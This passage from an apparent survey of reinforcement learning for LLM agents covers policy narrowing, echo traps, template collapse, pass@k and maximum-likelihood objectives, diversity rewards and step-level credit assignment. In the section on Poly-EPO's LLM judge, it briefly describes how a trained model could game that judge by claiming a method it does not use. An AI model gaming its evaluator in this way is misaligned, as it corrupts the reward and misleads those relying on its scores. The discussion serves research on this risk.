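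By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' trained agents beat the base model at every number of attempts tested, on four benchmarks including FrozenLake. The two teams trained different models, which may explain the disagreement, but using FrozenLake evidently does not by itself determine whether pass@k falls.

Zhai and colleagues also report a gain on questions that need two searches in sequence. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt, their agent solved 77 of 100 questions before GRPO and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. There is stronger evidence of a difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems. The GRPO agent solved nine questions that the supervised agent never solved,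 while the supervised agent solved one that the GRPO agent never did.

### RAGEN and the echo trap

Some agents stop working altogether during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RAGEN* by training the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Bandit, and the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options that are named after professions and have random payoffs. Each training batch contained 16 rollouts from each of eight starting points.

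In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training on Bandit, the agent wrote varied arguments about what the professions' names might imply for the payoffs, but later it repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap", in which an agent trained on its own output keeps reinforcing a few rewarded patterns of reasoning until it stops exploring and its performance declines.

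They looked for warning signs in the size of the gradient and in the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts from the same starting point. The table gives the approximate training step of each event in the PPO runs.

| Environment | Reward variability | Average reward | Gradient spikes begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | drops sharply at 40 | collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | reaches its low at 70 | peaks at 120 | 170 |
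| Sokoban | collapses near 10 | collapses near 10 | 110 |

Reward variability was an early warning sign in two of the three runs. The agents rarely recovered after the gradient spikes began. Entropy was less predictable. It declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on FrozenLake, but rose quickly or fluctuated in the GRPO runs that failed on Bandit and Sokoban. A failing policy can therefore become more random instead of narrower.

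Reward variability is also a poor measure of how much strategies differ. Sixteen attempts that succeed by different routes have zero reward variability if they all earn the same reward, and so do sixteen identical failures.

Training only on the starting points with the most variable rewards delayed the collapse. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse during the run. Training on WebShop did not collapse even without this filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge of language and its high initial rewards made that task easier to learn.

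### Template collapse

An agent's reasoning can look varied but have little to do with its situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers. For example, an agent might phrase "I should move the box towards the target" in several ways but use those same phrasings in every Sokoban puzzle, wherever the box is.

Let X be the input, including everything the agent has seen so far, and Z the reasoning it writes next. The entropy of the reasoning over all inputs splits into two parts:

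H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. Suppose there are two equally likely puzzles, one where the box must go left and one where it must go right. Four possible policies give these values, using natural logarithms:

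| Reasoning the policy writes | H(Z given X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts for "left", two others for "right", used equally often | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| The same two general texts for both puzzles, used equally often | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One text for "left", another for "right" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same single text for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy has undergone template collapse, but a monitor that tracks only conditional entropy would miss this because the first policy has the same conditional entropy. The third policy responds correctly to each puzzle, but in only one way per puzzle. Mutual information therefore does not measure policy diversity. It can be high when an agent has a single strategy per task, and low when the agent varies its reasoning for no useful reason.

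Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if the policy writes from a shared template in a fraction α of cases, regardless of the input, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value.

Mutual information between inputs and reasoning can't be computed exactly for long texts, so researchers estimate it from a training batch. They calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every input in the batch, then check how often the input that produced it gives the highest probability. With eight inputs, reasoning that ignored the input would be matched to the right input one time in eight.

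In the unfiltered runs, this matching accuracy fell before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and it has clear exceptions. In one set of Sokoban runs, the unfiltered agent had a matching accuracy of 54% and a peak success rate of 17%. Selecting training inputs by response length raised matching accuracy to 91% but left success at 16%, so an agent can describe its puzzle accurately and still choose bad moves. The most successful version reached 45% with a matching accuracy of only 36%.

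### Why might reasoning stop depending on the input?

Wang and colleagues blame a weak reward signal. They show that the gradient from the task reward, g(x), satisfies

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · C

where Var(R | x) is the variance of rewards among rollouts for input x, and C is the typical size of the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. With rewards of 1 and 0, the square root is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and 0.1 when 99% do. The KL and entropy terms do not depend on reward, so their gradients do not shrink in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms, together with sampling noise, then dominate the update and erase differences between inputs.

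Their measurements support the first half of the argument. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. They also ranked the inputs by reward variance and trained a separate Sokoban agent on each quarter. From the highest quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and estimated mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

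Noise in the weak updates is a more plausible cause of the loss of mutual information than the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's reasoning for the same input, and that reasoning also depends on the input. An appendix to the paper proves that a policy close enough to its reference model must have similar mutual information. In the training curves, runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy kept their mutual information, while the baseline lost it.

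The bound also works differently for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unless all the rewards are identical, this cancels the factor √Var(R | x), so small, accidental differences in reward produce full-sized updates.

The proposed remedy ranks inputs by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If five inputs have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first two remain. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, filtering raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. Scores hardly changed on two mathematics tasks where the model already scored above 90%. Other comparisons with the same model and filter on Sokoban show gains of 3 to 20 percentage points, so it is more certain that filtering helps there than how much it helps.

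Filtering can also discard useful data. With GRPO on FrozenLake, where inputs had similar reward variances, filtering lowered success by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another. When the game became almost entirely random, the benefit of filtering disappeared because reward differences no longer reflected better or worse play. None of these results shows whether filtering preserves alternative strategies for the same puzzle.

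### Does reasoning before acting limit exploration?

Agents usually write some reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, report that this makes the action more predictable, an effect they call exploration contraction. In ALFWorld, action entropy, the average entropy of the action tokens alone, was generally lower when the agent reasoned first.

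An agent's action entropy after reasoning can fall without the agent trying fewer actions. Suppose it writes "check the dresser" in half its attempts and "check the toilet" in the other half, and always does what it has written. Given either piece of reasoning, its action entropy is zero, but across attempts it still divides its visits equally between the two places. To show that the agent explores less, one would have to count its actions across many samples of reasoning.

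The success rates suggest that reasoning can interfere with learning. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on ALFWorld and WebShop, with and without reasoning. Removing the reasoning improved success rates in all four comparisons with GRPO, but in only one of the four with PPO.

Their remedy, Act-before-Reasoning, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes a justification, with a higher temperature at the tokens where actions diverge. In the second, it reasons before acting, as usual. The table gives ALFWorld success rates in percent.

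| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reasoning first | 73 | 78 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 78 | 82 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 84 | 87 |
| Act-before-Reasoning | 83 | 86 |

On WebShop, the method raised success from 57% to 64% for the smaller model and from 65% to 69% for the larger. Without the first stage, the smaller model did no better than with ordinary GRPO on either benchmark, so acting first seems to help. But on ALFWorld the full method only matched GRPO without reasoning. Its advantage there is that the finished agent still explains its actions before taking them. Zhang and Zhang do not report how many routes the agent uses.

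### When the tool-call format breaks

An agent that loses the ability to format its actions can suddenly drop to near-zero success, which can look like an extreme loss of strategies. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on tasks that require several calls to software tools. GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score from 3.5% to zero and Qwen3-1.7B's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

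The failure involved control tokens, the markers that the software uses to find where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. Training made some of these tokens far too likely. At first they appeared in the middle of ordinary text. Eventually the model opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn without naming a tool.

Hao and colleagues then tested the first model on unfamiliar tools in two formats. In the format used for training, its score fell from 31.6% before GRPO to zero afterwards. In the other format, it fell only from 26.0% to 24.75%. The model had therefore kept most of its ability to use tools, but could no longer show it in the training format. This evidence covers only simpler tool use, because the model scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the second format both before and after training.

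Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training prevented this breakdown. The best version, which also trained the model on written reviews of its attempts, raised the first model's average score on the original tasks to 25.75%, but its score in the unfamiliar format fell to 12%. This training therefore made the model more dependent on the format it had practised.

### How often do researchers count an agent's strategies?

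Most studies of agents measure rewards, entropy or pass@k, and few count strategies directly. Fu and colleagues come closest in a realistic environment, by comparing routes through ALFWorld. Zhai and colleagues also analysed their search agent's strategies, and conclude that training shifts probability towards existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. They attribute most of the improvement to how the agent uses what it finds, rather than what it searches for.

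Two studies measured actions more directly, but in agents trained without reinforcement learning. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) examines supervised fine-tuning on board games. The models often lost more variety in their moves than their accuracy required, especially when they reasoned before choosing a move. Training on several optimal moves for each position reduced this loss of variety.

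In *Align While Search* (2025), GPT-4o-mini searched for objects in simulated homes with different layouts. Its ratio of distinct trajectories was 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a method designed to adapt the search to new observations. The repetition continued after supervised fine-tuning. When objects moved to new places in familiar layouts, more than half of the failures followed search sequences like those in the training data. Agents can therefore be repetitive before reinforcement learning begins, so measuring how much repetition reward maximisation adds requires counting strategies before and after training.

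## How does narrowing affect exploration, and can exploration be rewarded?

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain, in the hope of finding something better. A policy-gradient algorithm learns only from the trajectories its policy samples, so a policy that narrows also explores less. A strategy the policy rarely tries gets little reinforcement and becomes rarer still, even if it always works.

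### How often does training miss a strategy?

If a correct strategy has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight rollouts leaves it out with probability 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. The omission does no harm when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, because GRPO then makes no reward-driven update. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that a group omits the strategy and still causes an update. Let τ be the strategy's probability, μ the success rate and N the group size. Start with the chance of omitting the strategy, then subtract the chance that every rollout succeeds in some other way and the chance that every rollout fails:

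P(update without the strategy) = (1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The table gives this chance for τ = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, alongside results from Qwen2.5-7B, which Plyusov and colleagues trained with five group sizes and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Rollouts per group | Chance of an update without the strategy | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
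| 4 | 84 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 92 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 85 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 72 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Pass@256 is lowest at the group size where the chance of a harmful omission is highest. The match is partly coincidence, because the location of the peak depends on τ and μ, which both vary across real problems. Groups of two may also preserve pass@256 because they cause fewer updates.

When a strategy is missing from the group of samples used for an update, the update can make that strategy less likely even as accuracy rises. Suppose strategy A has probability 0.49, strategy B has 0.01, and the remaining 0.5 is spread over thousands of wrong answers. If an update raises A's logit by 0.1 and leaves the others alone, A's probability rises to 0.515 and B's falls to 0.0095, because the probabilities must add up to 1. B also loses probability in the gradient flow model, which averages over all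 possible groups, so the groups that include B don't make up for the loss.

As a remedy, Plyusov and colleagues multiply a group's advantages by (1 − share of successes)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven successes out of eight then gets 0.35 of its usual weight, and a group with one success gets 0.94. With eight rollouts, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. But lowering the learning rate alone, to match the smaller average update, raised pass@256 to 69.2%, and a KL penalty raised it to 72.0%. On these benchmarks, most of the gain in pass@256 may therefore come from changing the model less.

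The same reweighting also helped in mazes where only one path counted as correct. Across several group sizes, final pass@256 ranged from 67% to 77% with GRPO and from 76% to 97% with the reweighted version. Pass@256 rose even though there were no alternative strategies to preserve, so a higher pass@k does not by itself show that a model has more strategies per problem. The evidence of diversity is more direct for the mathematics models, because GPT-5.1 rated the reweighted model's strategies as more diverse on all four benchmarks it judged.

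### Exploring over time and within a batch

Narrowing on solved problems can also reduce exploration on unsolved ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the attempts a model made during training with the same number of attempts by its base model. The model in training solved new questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more in total. On questions it had not yet solved, the model in training had also tried fewer distinct answers than the base model. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so this loss of diversity must have spread from other questions through shared parameters.

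Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploration. In historical exploration, the model tries answers it has seldom given during training. This helps it find correct answers that it can then learn to give reliably, which raises pass@1. In batch exploration, the model gives different answers within the current group of attempts. This raises pass@k because it helps when a user samples several answers.

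A model can vary its answers over its history without varying them within a group, and the reverse is also possible. It could give the same answer eight times in one group, then a different answer eight times in the next, and so cover many answers over time. Or it could give the same eight distinct answers in every group and never try a ninth.

Their historical bonus borrows from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which favours options with few previous trials. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of n(x, a) times, the bonus is

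b = 1 / √n(x, a)

up to a maximum of 1, multiplied by a small coefficient. This helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages the model to revisit wrong answers, although a single check is enough to show that an answer is wrong. They therefore subtract a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains from the bonus until its fourth appearance and loses after that. Groups in which every answer is correct get no bonus or penalty.

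The batch version instead penalises each attempt by the share of the group that repeats its answer. If six of eight attempts answer 12 and two answer 15, the penalties are 5/8 and 1/8 before they are multiplied by the coefficient. The table shows the final models' average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, across four mathematics tests. "Historical" is the version with the constant.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Historical | Batch |
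|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easier | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Of these three methods, the historical bonus gave the highest pass@1 in three of the four cases, and the batch penalty gave the highest pass@32 in all four. Neither prevented a decline late in training. GRPO's best pass@32 during training was higher than the batch penalty's final score in every case, so stopping GRPO early might preserve success over many attempts better than the penalty does.

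These bonuses reward different answers rather than different strategies. A mathematics question usually has one correct answer, so two unrelated derivations of it count as a repetition. In groups of eight, the batch method raised the number of distinct answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. The method broadens the search for a correct answer but does not directly preserve different ways of reaching it.

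### Training for success in k attempts

Another approach is to make pass@k the training objective. As in Yuan and colleagues' analysis of overtraining, a small increase in a problem's success rate p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so the gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

Ordinary training maximises the success rate p and gives its gradient a weight of 1 on every problem. With k = 8, the weight is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 0.06 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. This shift of training towards hard problems is meant to counter what *POPE* (2026) calls ray interference, in which improving on problems the model can already solve competes with progress on new ones.

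*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates this gradient from n attempts, where n can be larger than k. It averages over every possible set of k attempts and gives each attempt credit for the sets that contain it and include a success. Suppose n = 8 and k = 4. If one attempt succeeds, it receives 0.50 and each failure receives 0.21. If four succeed, each success receives 0.50 and each failure 0.49. If five or more succeed, every set of four contains a success, so all eight attempts receive 0.50 and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

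They trained Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives test results in percent.

| Model and task | Ordinary training: pass@1 / pass@16 | Training for k = 8: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |

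Pass@16 rose by 5 to 11 points and pass@1 fell by 2 to 4. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and pass@1 afterwards. This kept most of the benefit for multiple attempts without lowering pass@1.

There was no trade-off on harder tasks. The visual puzzles in the easy part of ARC-AGI-1 were still difficult for these models, and Gemma2-9B solved only 12% of its training puzzles even once during ordinary training. Training for k = 8 raised this to 84%, and raised pass@1 on new puzzles from 2% to 27%. With an entropy bonus, the model solved only 25% of the training puzzles and reached a pass@1 of 4%. Better exploration can therefore improve pass@1 too, when ordinary training has too few successes to learn from.

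The method also works for scores other than 0 and 1. The objective is then the expected best score among k attempts. To make training more stable, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator for this case whose advantages average to zero.

Training on pass@k does not directly reward using several strategies, because pass@k depends only on p. For a single problem, its gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one and differs only in length. With exact averages, the policy that starts with probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B still has odds of 4.8 to 1 in favour of A if it reaches 99% accuracy. But for k = 8 the gradient becomes so small on solved problems that training practically stops before then, and at 90% accuracy the odds are only 2.2 to 1. This preserves strategies in much the same way as early stopping.

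### From pass@k to maximum likelihood

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, combine all values of k instead of choosing one. Maximum likelihood is the standard objective of supervised training, and here it means maximising log p. The series log(1 − u) = −(u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …), with u = 1 − p, gives

log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ / k

Each term contains the chance that k attempts all fail. Differentiating gives

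∇log p = Σₖ (1/k) ∇pass@k = (1/p) ∇p

Maximum likelihood is a weighted mixture of every pass@k objective, and ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. Maximum likelihood gives rare successes a large weight because it scales them by 1/p, where p is the probability of success. When p is 1%, the weight is 100.

N rollouts cannot estimate the whole series, but the new method, MaxRL, uses them to estimate its first N terms. It adds up the gradients of the successful rollouts, as ordinary policy gradient does, but divides by the number of successes instead of by N. More rollouts therefore change the objective by adding terms, as well as making the estimate less noisy. The version used in training also subtracts a baseline and skips groups with no success, which reduces the number of terms by one.

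The table shows how much weight each objective gives to a small increase in p. The weights for GRPO assume a large group.

| Success rate | Ordinary | GRPO | pass@8 | MaxRL, 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | almost 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | almost 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

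GRPO gives as much weight to problems the model almost always solves as to those it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems, but they leave the question to future work.

In one test of MaxRL, a small network was trained to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with four rollouts per maze outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. In a second test, a 360-million-parameter language model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook the other methods at about epoch 30 and lost much less pass@k.

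They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, and its pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

MaxRL also depends only on p, so it does not favour a rare correct strategy over a common one on the same problem. Its better pass@k is therefore evidence that shifting effort between problems helps, but not that the model learned more ways to solve each one. Unlike training for pass@8, MaxRL keeps training on problems that are nearly solved. It currently requires rewards of 1 or 0.

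### Rewarding a varied set of attempts

Rewarding several strategies directly requires a score for a whole set of attempts, because no single attempt is varied on its own. This is the idea behind set reinforcement learning. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score a set of n attempts by

f = average reward × (number of distinct strategies / n)

A set scores zero if every attempt fails, and scores low if all its successes use one strategy.

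The algorithm samples more than n attempts, forms every possible set of n and subtracts the average score from each set's score. An attempt's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. Suppose there are four attempts and n = 2. Two attempts succeed with strategy A, one succeeds with B and one fails with C. The pair of A attempts scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Each pair of A and B scores 1, and every pair containing C scores 0.5. The average over the six pairs is 0.67.

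| Attempt | Average score of its pairs | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct (each of two) | 0.67 | 0 |
| B, correct | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| C, wrong | 0.50 | −0.17 |

Ordinary training would reinforce all three successes equally. Here only the rarer one gains.

A wrong attempt can also have a positive advantage if it tries something new. Orney and colleagues intend this because a promising method may fail several times before the model carries it out correctly. They show that under a pass@n objective, a wrong attempt has an average advantage of −p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the model's accuracy. This is never positive. If a bonus is added to the reward, a wrong attempt can have a positive advantage only if the bonus exceeds p. With a bonus of at most 0.5, for example, this cannot happen once accuracy exceeds 50%.

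This optimism has a cost. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed with the same strategy, the eighth fails with a different one, and n = 4. Sets without the failure score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while sets with it score 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. The failure gets an advantage of +0.06 and each success gets −0.01. If a problem has only one correct strategy and every failure counts as a new one, the expected score for a failure rate q is

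E[f] = (4 + 8q − 12q²) / 16

The product is highest at q = 1/3, so the best policy under the objective would fail a third of the time. The calculation is simplified, since real failures often resemble one another and training on other problems also affects the model, but it shows that the product does not always balance accuracy and variety sensibly.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics problems as Tajwar and colleagues, with eight rollouts per problem. On six test sets, Poly-EPO's pass@k was up to 20% higher than that of the comparison methods. The base model overtook GRPO from as few as 32 attempts, and also overtook a version of GRPO with a separate diversity bonus. During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 steps of GRPO, stayed roughly level when the bonus was added, and rose steadily with Poly-EPO.

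On two simpler tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model found more than five times as many successful strategies with Poly-EPO as with GRPO. One task was multiplication, where the model could break up the numbers in different ways. The other asked for a pair of numbers satisfying an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Each different pair counted as a strategy, so substituting x = 1 and then x = 2 would count as two strategies even though the method is the same.

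Extending the approach to agents is harder. In the full version of set reinforcement learning, the policy samples n actions in every situation it reaches, so the number of situations multiplies by n at each step. Sampling four actions per situation leads to 1,024 situations after five steps. Poly-EPO avoids this by treating a whole response as a single action.

### Who decides that two strategies differ?

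In the mathematics experiments, another language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, acts as a judge and groups all the attempts at a problem by strategy. Its prompt includes examples and instructions to ignore tone and phrasing. But because the grouping affects the reward, the model being trained can gain by misleading the judge. It could write "I will use generating functions" and then do the usual algebra, or try an unsuitable method just because it looks new. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be vulnerable to this kind of reward hacking. They also expect the judge to struggle with long responses, because it has to compare all the attempts at once.

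The same judge model measured the rise in strategies during training, so that rise partly reflects the model learning to score well with the judge. The higher pass@k does not depend on the judge, so it is stronger evidence that training helped, but it does not show that training added strategies. A different judge or human readers could check the groupings, as Yu and colleagues did when they checked their strategy counts against human judgements.

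Simpler rules are harder to exploit but measure less. Song and colleagues use a program to compare final answers. They leave the answer's tokens out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to the answer. If the bonus applied to those tokens too, the model could collect it by reasoning as usual and writing a different number at the end.

### Do agents explore when they know they should?

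An agent can also explore within a single attempt, by testing several options before settling on one. This differs from policy diversity, because an agent that always presses ten buttons in the same order explores all ten but uses only one strategy.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 models on bandit problems, in which each button has an unknown average payoff and the agent has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models usually settled early on the best button they had found.

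The main problem was a failure to act on correct reasoning. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

In a bandit problem, reward-maximising fine-tuning made the smallest model explore more. Its coverage of the buttons fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. Exploration earns reward in this task because information from early presses leads to higher payoffs later in the same attempt. An agent that gets a single reward for completing a familiar chore has no such reason to try another way of doing it, so the result is consistent with the narrowing seen elsewhere.

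Even after training, the model explored too little. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a new button during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Making the model try every button once at the start helped most. The largest model then performed almost as well as UCB, so the models could use information well once they had it.

Later tests found similar behaviour in stronger models. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (*Failing to Explore*, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the peak of a hidden function, the best node in a tree or the best settings for a group of switches. Each task contained an attractive but inferior option. They compared the models with short programs that mix random search and local improvement. The table gives scores as percentages of the best possible result.

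| Task and number of queries | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden function, 36 | 85 | 94 |
| Tree, 36 | 58 | 94 |
| Tree, 60 | 77 | 97 |
| Switches, 36 | 68 | 77 |
| Switches, 48 | 78 | 84 |

No model beat the simple programs on any task, though a small Qwen3 model came within two points on the tree with 60 queries. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 85% on the hidden function without extended reasoning and 61% with it. The tasks penalise early commitment by design, so the gap between the models and the simple programs may be smaller in ordinary work. The study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether this training caused the problem.

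Dividing the queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot beat the best possible single run on their tasks, so the gain means that the models' single runs were far from optimal. A new run can avoid an early mistake made in a previous one, but only if the agent's policy is varied enough to begin differently. Replacing the full history with regular summaries of what the agent had learned also helped.

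## How does credit assignment affect which strategies survive?

An agent that attempts a household chore in 30 actions usually gets a single reward at the end, and GRPO gives all 30 actions the same advantage. GRPO therefore reinforces every action when the agent succeeds, including searching an empty drawer and any mistakes it later corrected, and penalises every action when the agent fails, including sensible ones.

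Over many attempts these errors average out, because an action that helps appears more often in successes than in failures. But in a group of eight attempts, luck can easily outweigh an action's real effect.

### How an irrelevant move becomes a habit

Suppose an agent starts a chore by glancing at a shelf half the time and by opening a drawer the other half. Neither move affects the result, and the agent succeeds in half its attempts. In one group of eight attempts, it makes each move four times. By chance, three of the shelf attempts succeed and only one of the drawer attempts does.

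Half the rewards are 1, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2 for the shelf opening and −2 for the drawer opening. If each opening has its own logit and the learning rate is 1, the update raises the shelf's logit by 0.25 and lowers the drawer's by the same amount, so the probability of the shelf opening rises from 50% to 62%.

The next group will probably contain more shelf openings, among both its successes and its failures, so the average update still favours neither opening. But the update from a single group usually favours one of them. With four attempts using each opening, the two have unequal numbers of successes 73% of the time. These random changes accumulate, and an opening that becomes rare seldom recovers.

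A slightly harmful move can survive the same way. If the shelf opening lowered the success rate from 50% to 45%, it would still have more successes than the drawer opening in 31% of such groups, and fewer in 42%. An agent's first few moves often determine its whole route, so this luck can decide which strategy survives.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, or group-in-group policy optimisation, gives each action a second advantage of its own. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start with eight attempts at the same task from the same starting point and compute the usual trajectory-level advantage, A_traj. They then look for environment states that occur more than once, in different attempts or within one attempt that returns to an earlier state. All the actions taken from such a state form a group. Each action's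 return counts only the rewards from that step onwards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The step-level advantage compares this return with the others in the group, and the total adds the two levels together:

A_step = (Rₜ − group mean) / F

A = A_traj + ω·A_step

F is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1, and the weight ω is 1 in the experiments.

In the first attempt of one of their WebShop examples, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, goes back, then clicks the first item, which is correct, and buys it. In the second attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same page and eventually fails. With γ = 0.95 and the purchase right after the correct click, the three actions from the results page have returns of 0.86 for the second item, 0.95 for the first and 0 for "next page". With F = 1, their step-level advantages are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The actions are ranked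 correctly, but the mistaken click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

The table gives average success rates over three runs, in percent.

| Model and environment | GRPO | GiGPO, F = standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
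| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

With F = 1, the gains over GRPO were 9 to 13 points. Removing either level of advantage lowered success substantially. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

GiGPO does not fix the shelf example. All eight attempts begin in the same state, so the step-level group for the first move contains the same eight outcomes as the trajectory-level group. If all successes take the same number of steps and F is the standard deviation, the two advantages are identical, and the accidental push towards the shelf doubles. The method helps more at later steps, where it compares an action only with alternatives from the same state, regardless of how the agent got there. Discounting also helps a little if glancing at the shelf takes an extra step.

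### What a collapsed policy leaves to compare

Both levels of advantage depend on differences between attempts. Equal rewards leave GRPO's trajectory-level advantages at zero, and step-level credit has a similar limit. If all eight attempts take the same action a in state s, the step-level advantages cannot change that action's probability, even when the attempts end differently. Assuming the model sees the same text each time, their combined effect is

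Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(a | s) = ∇log π(a | s) · Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

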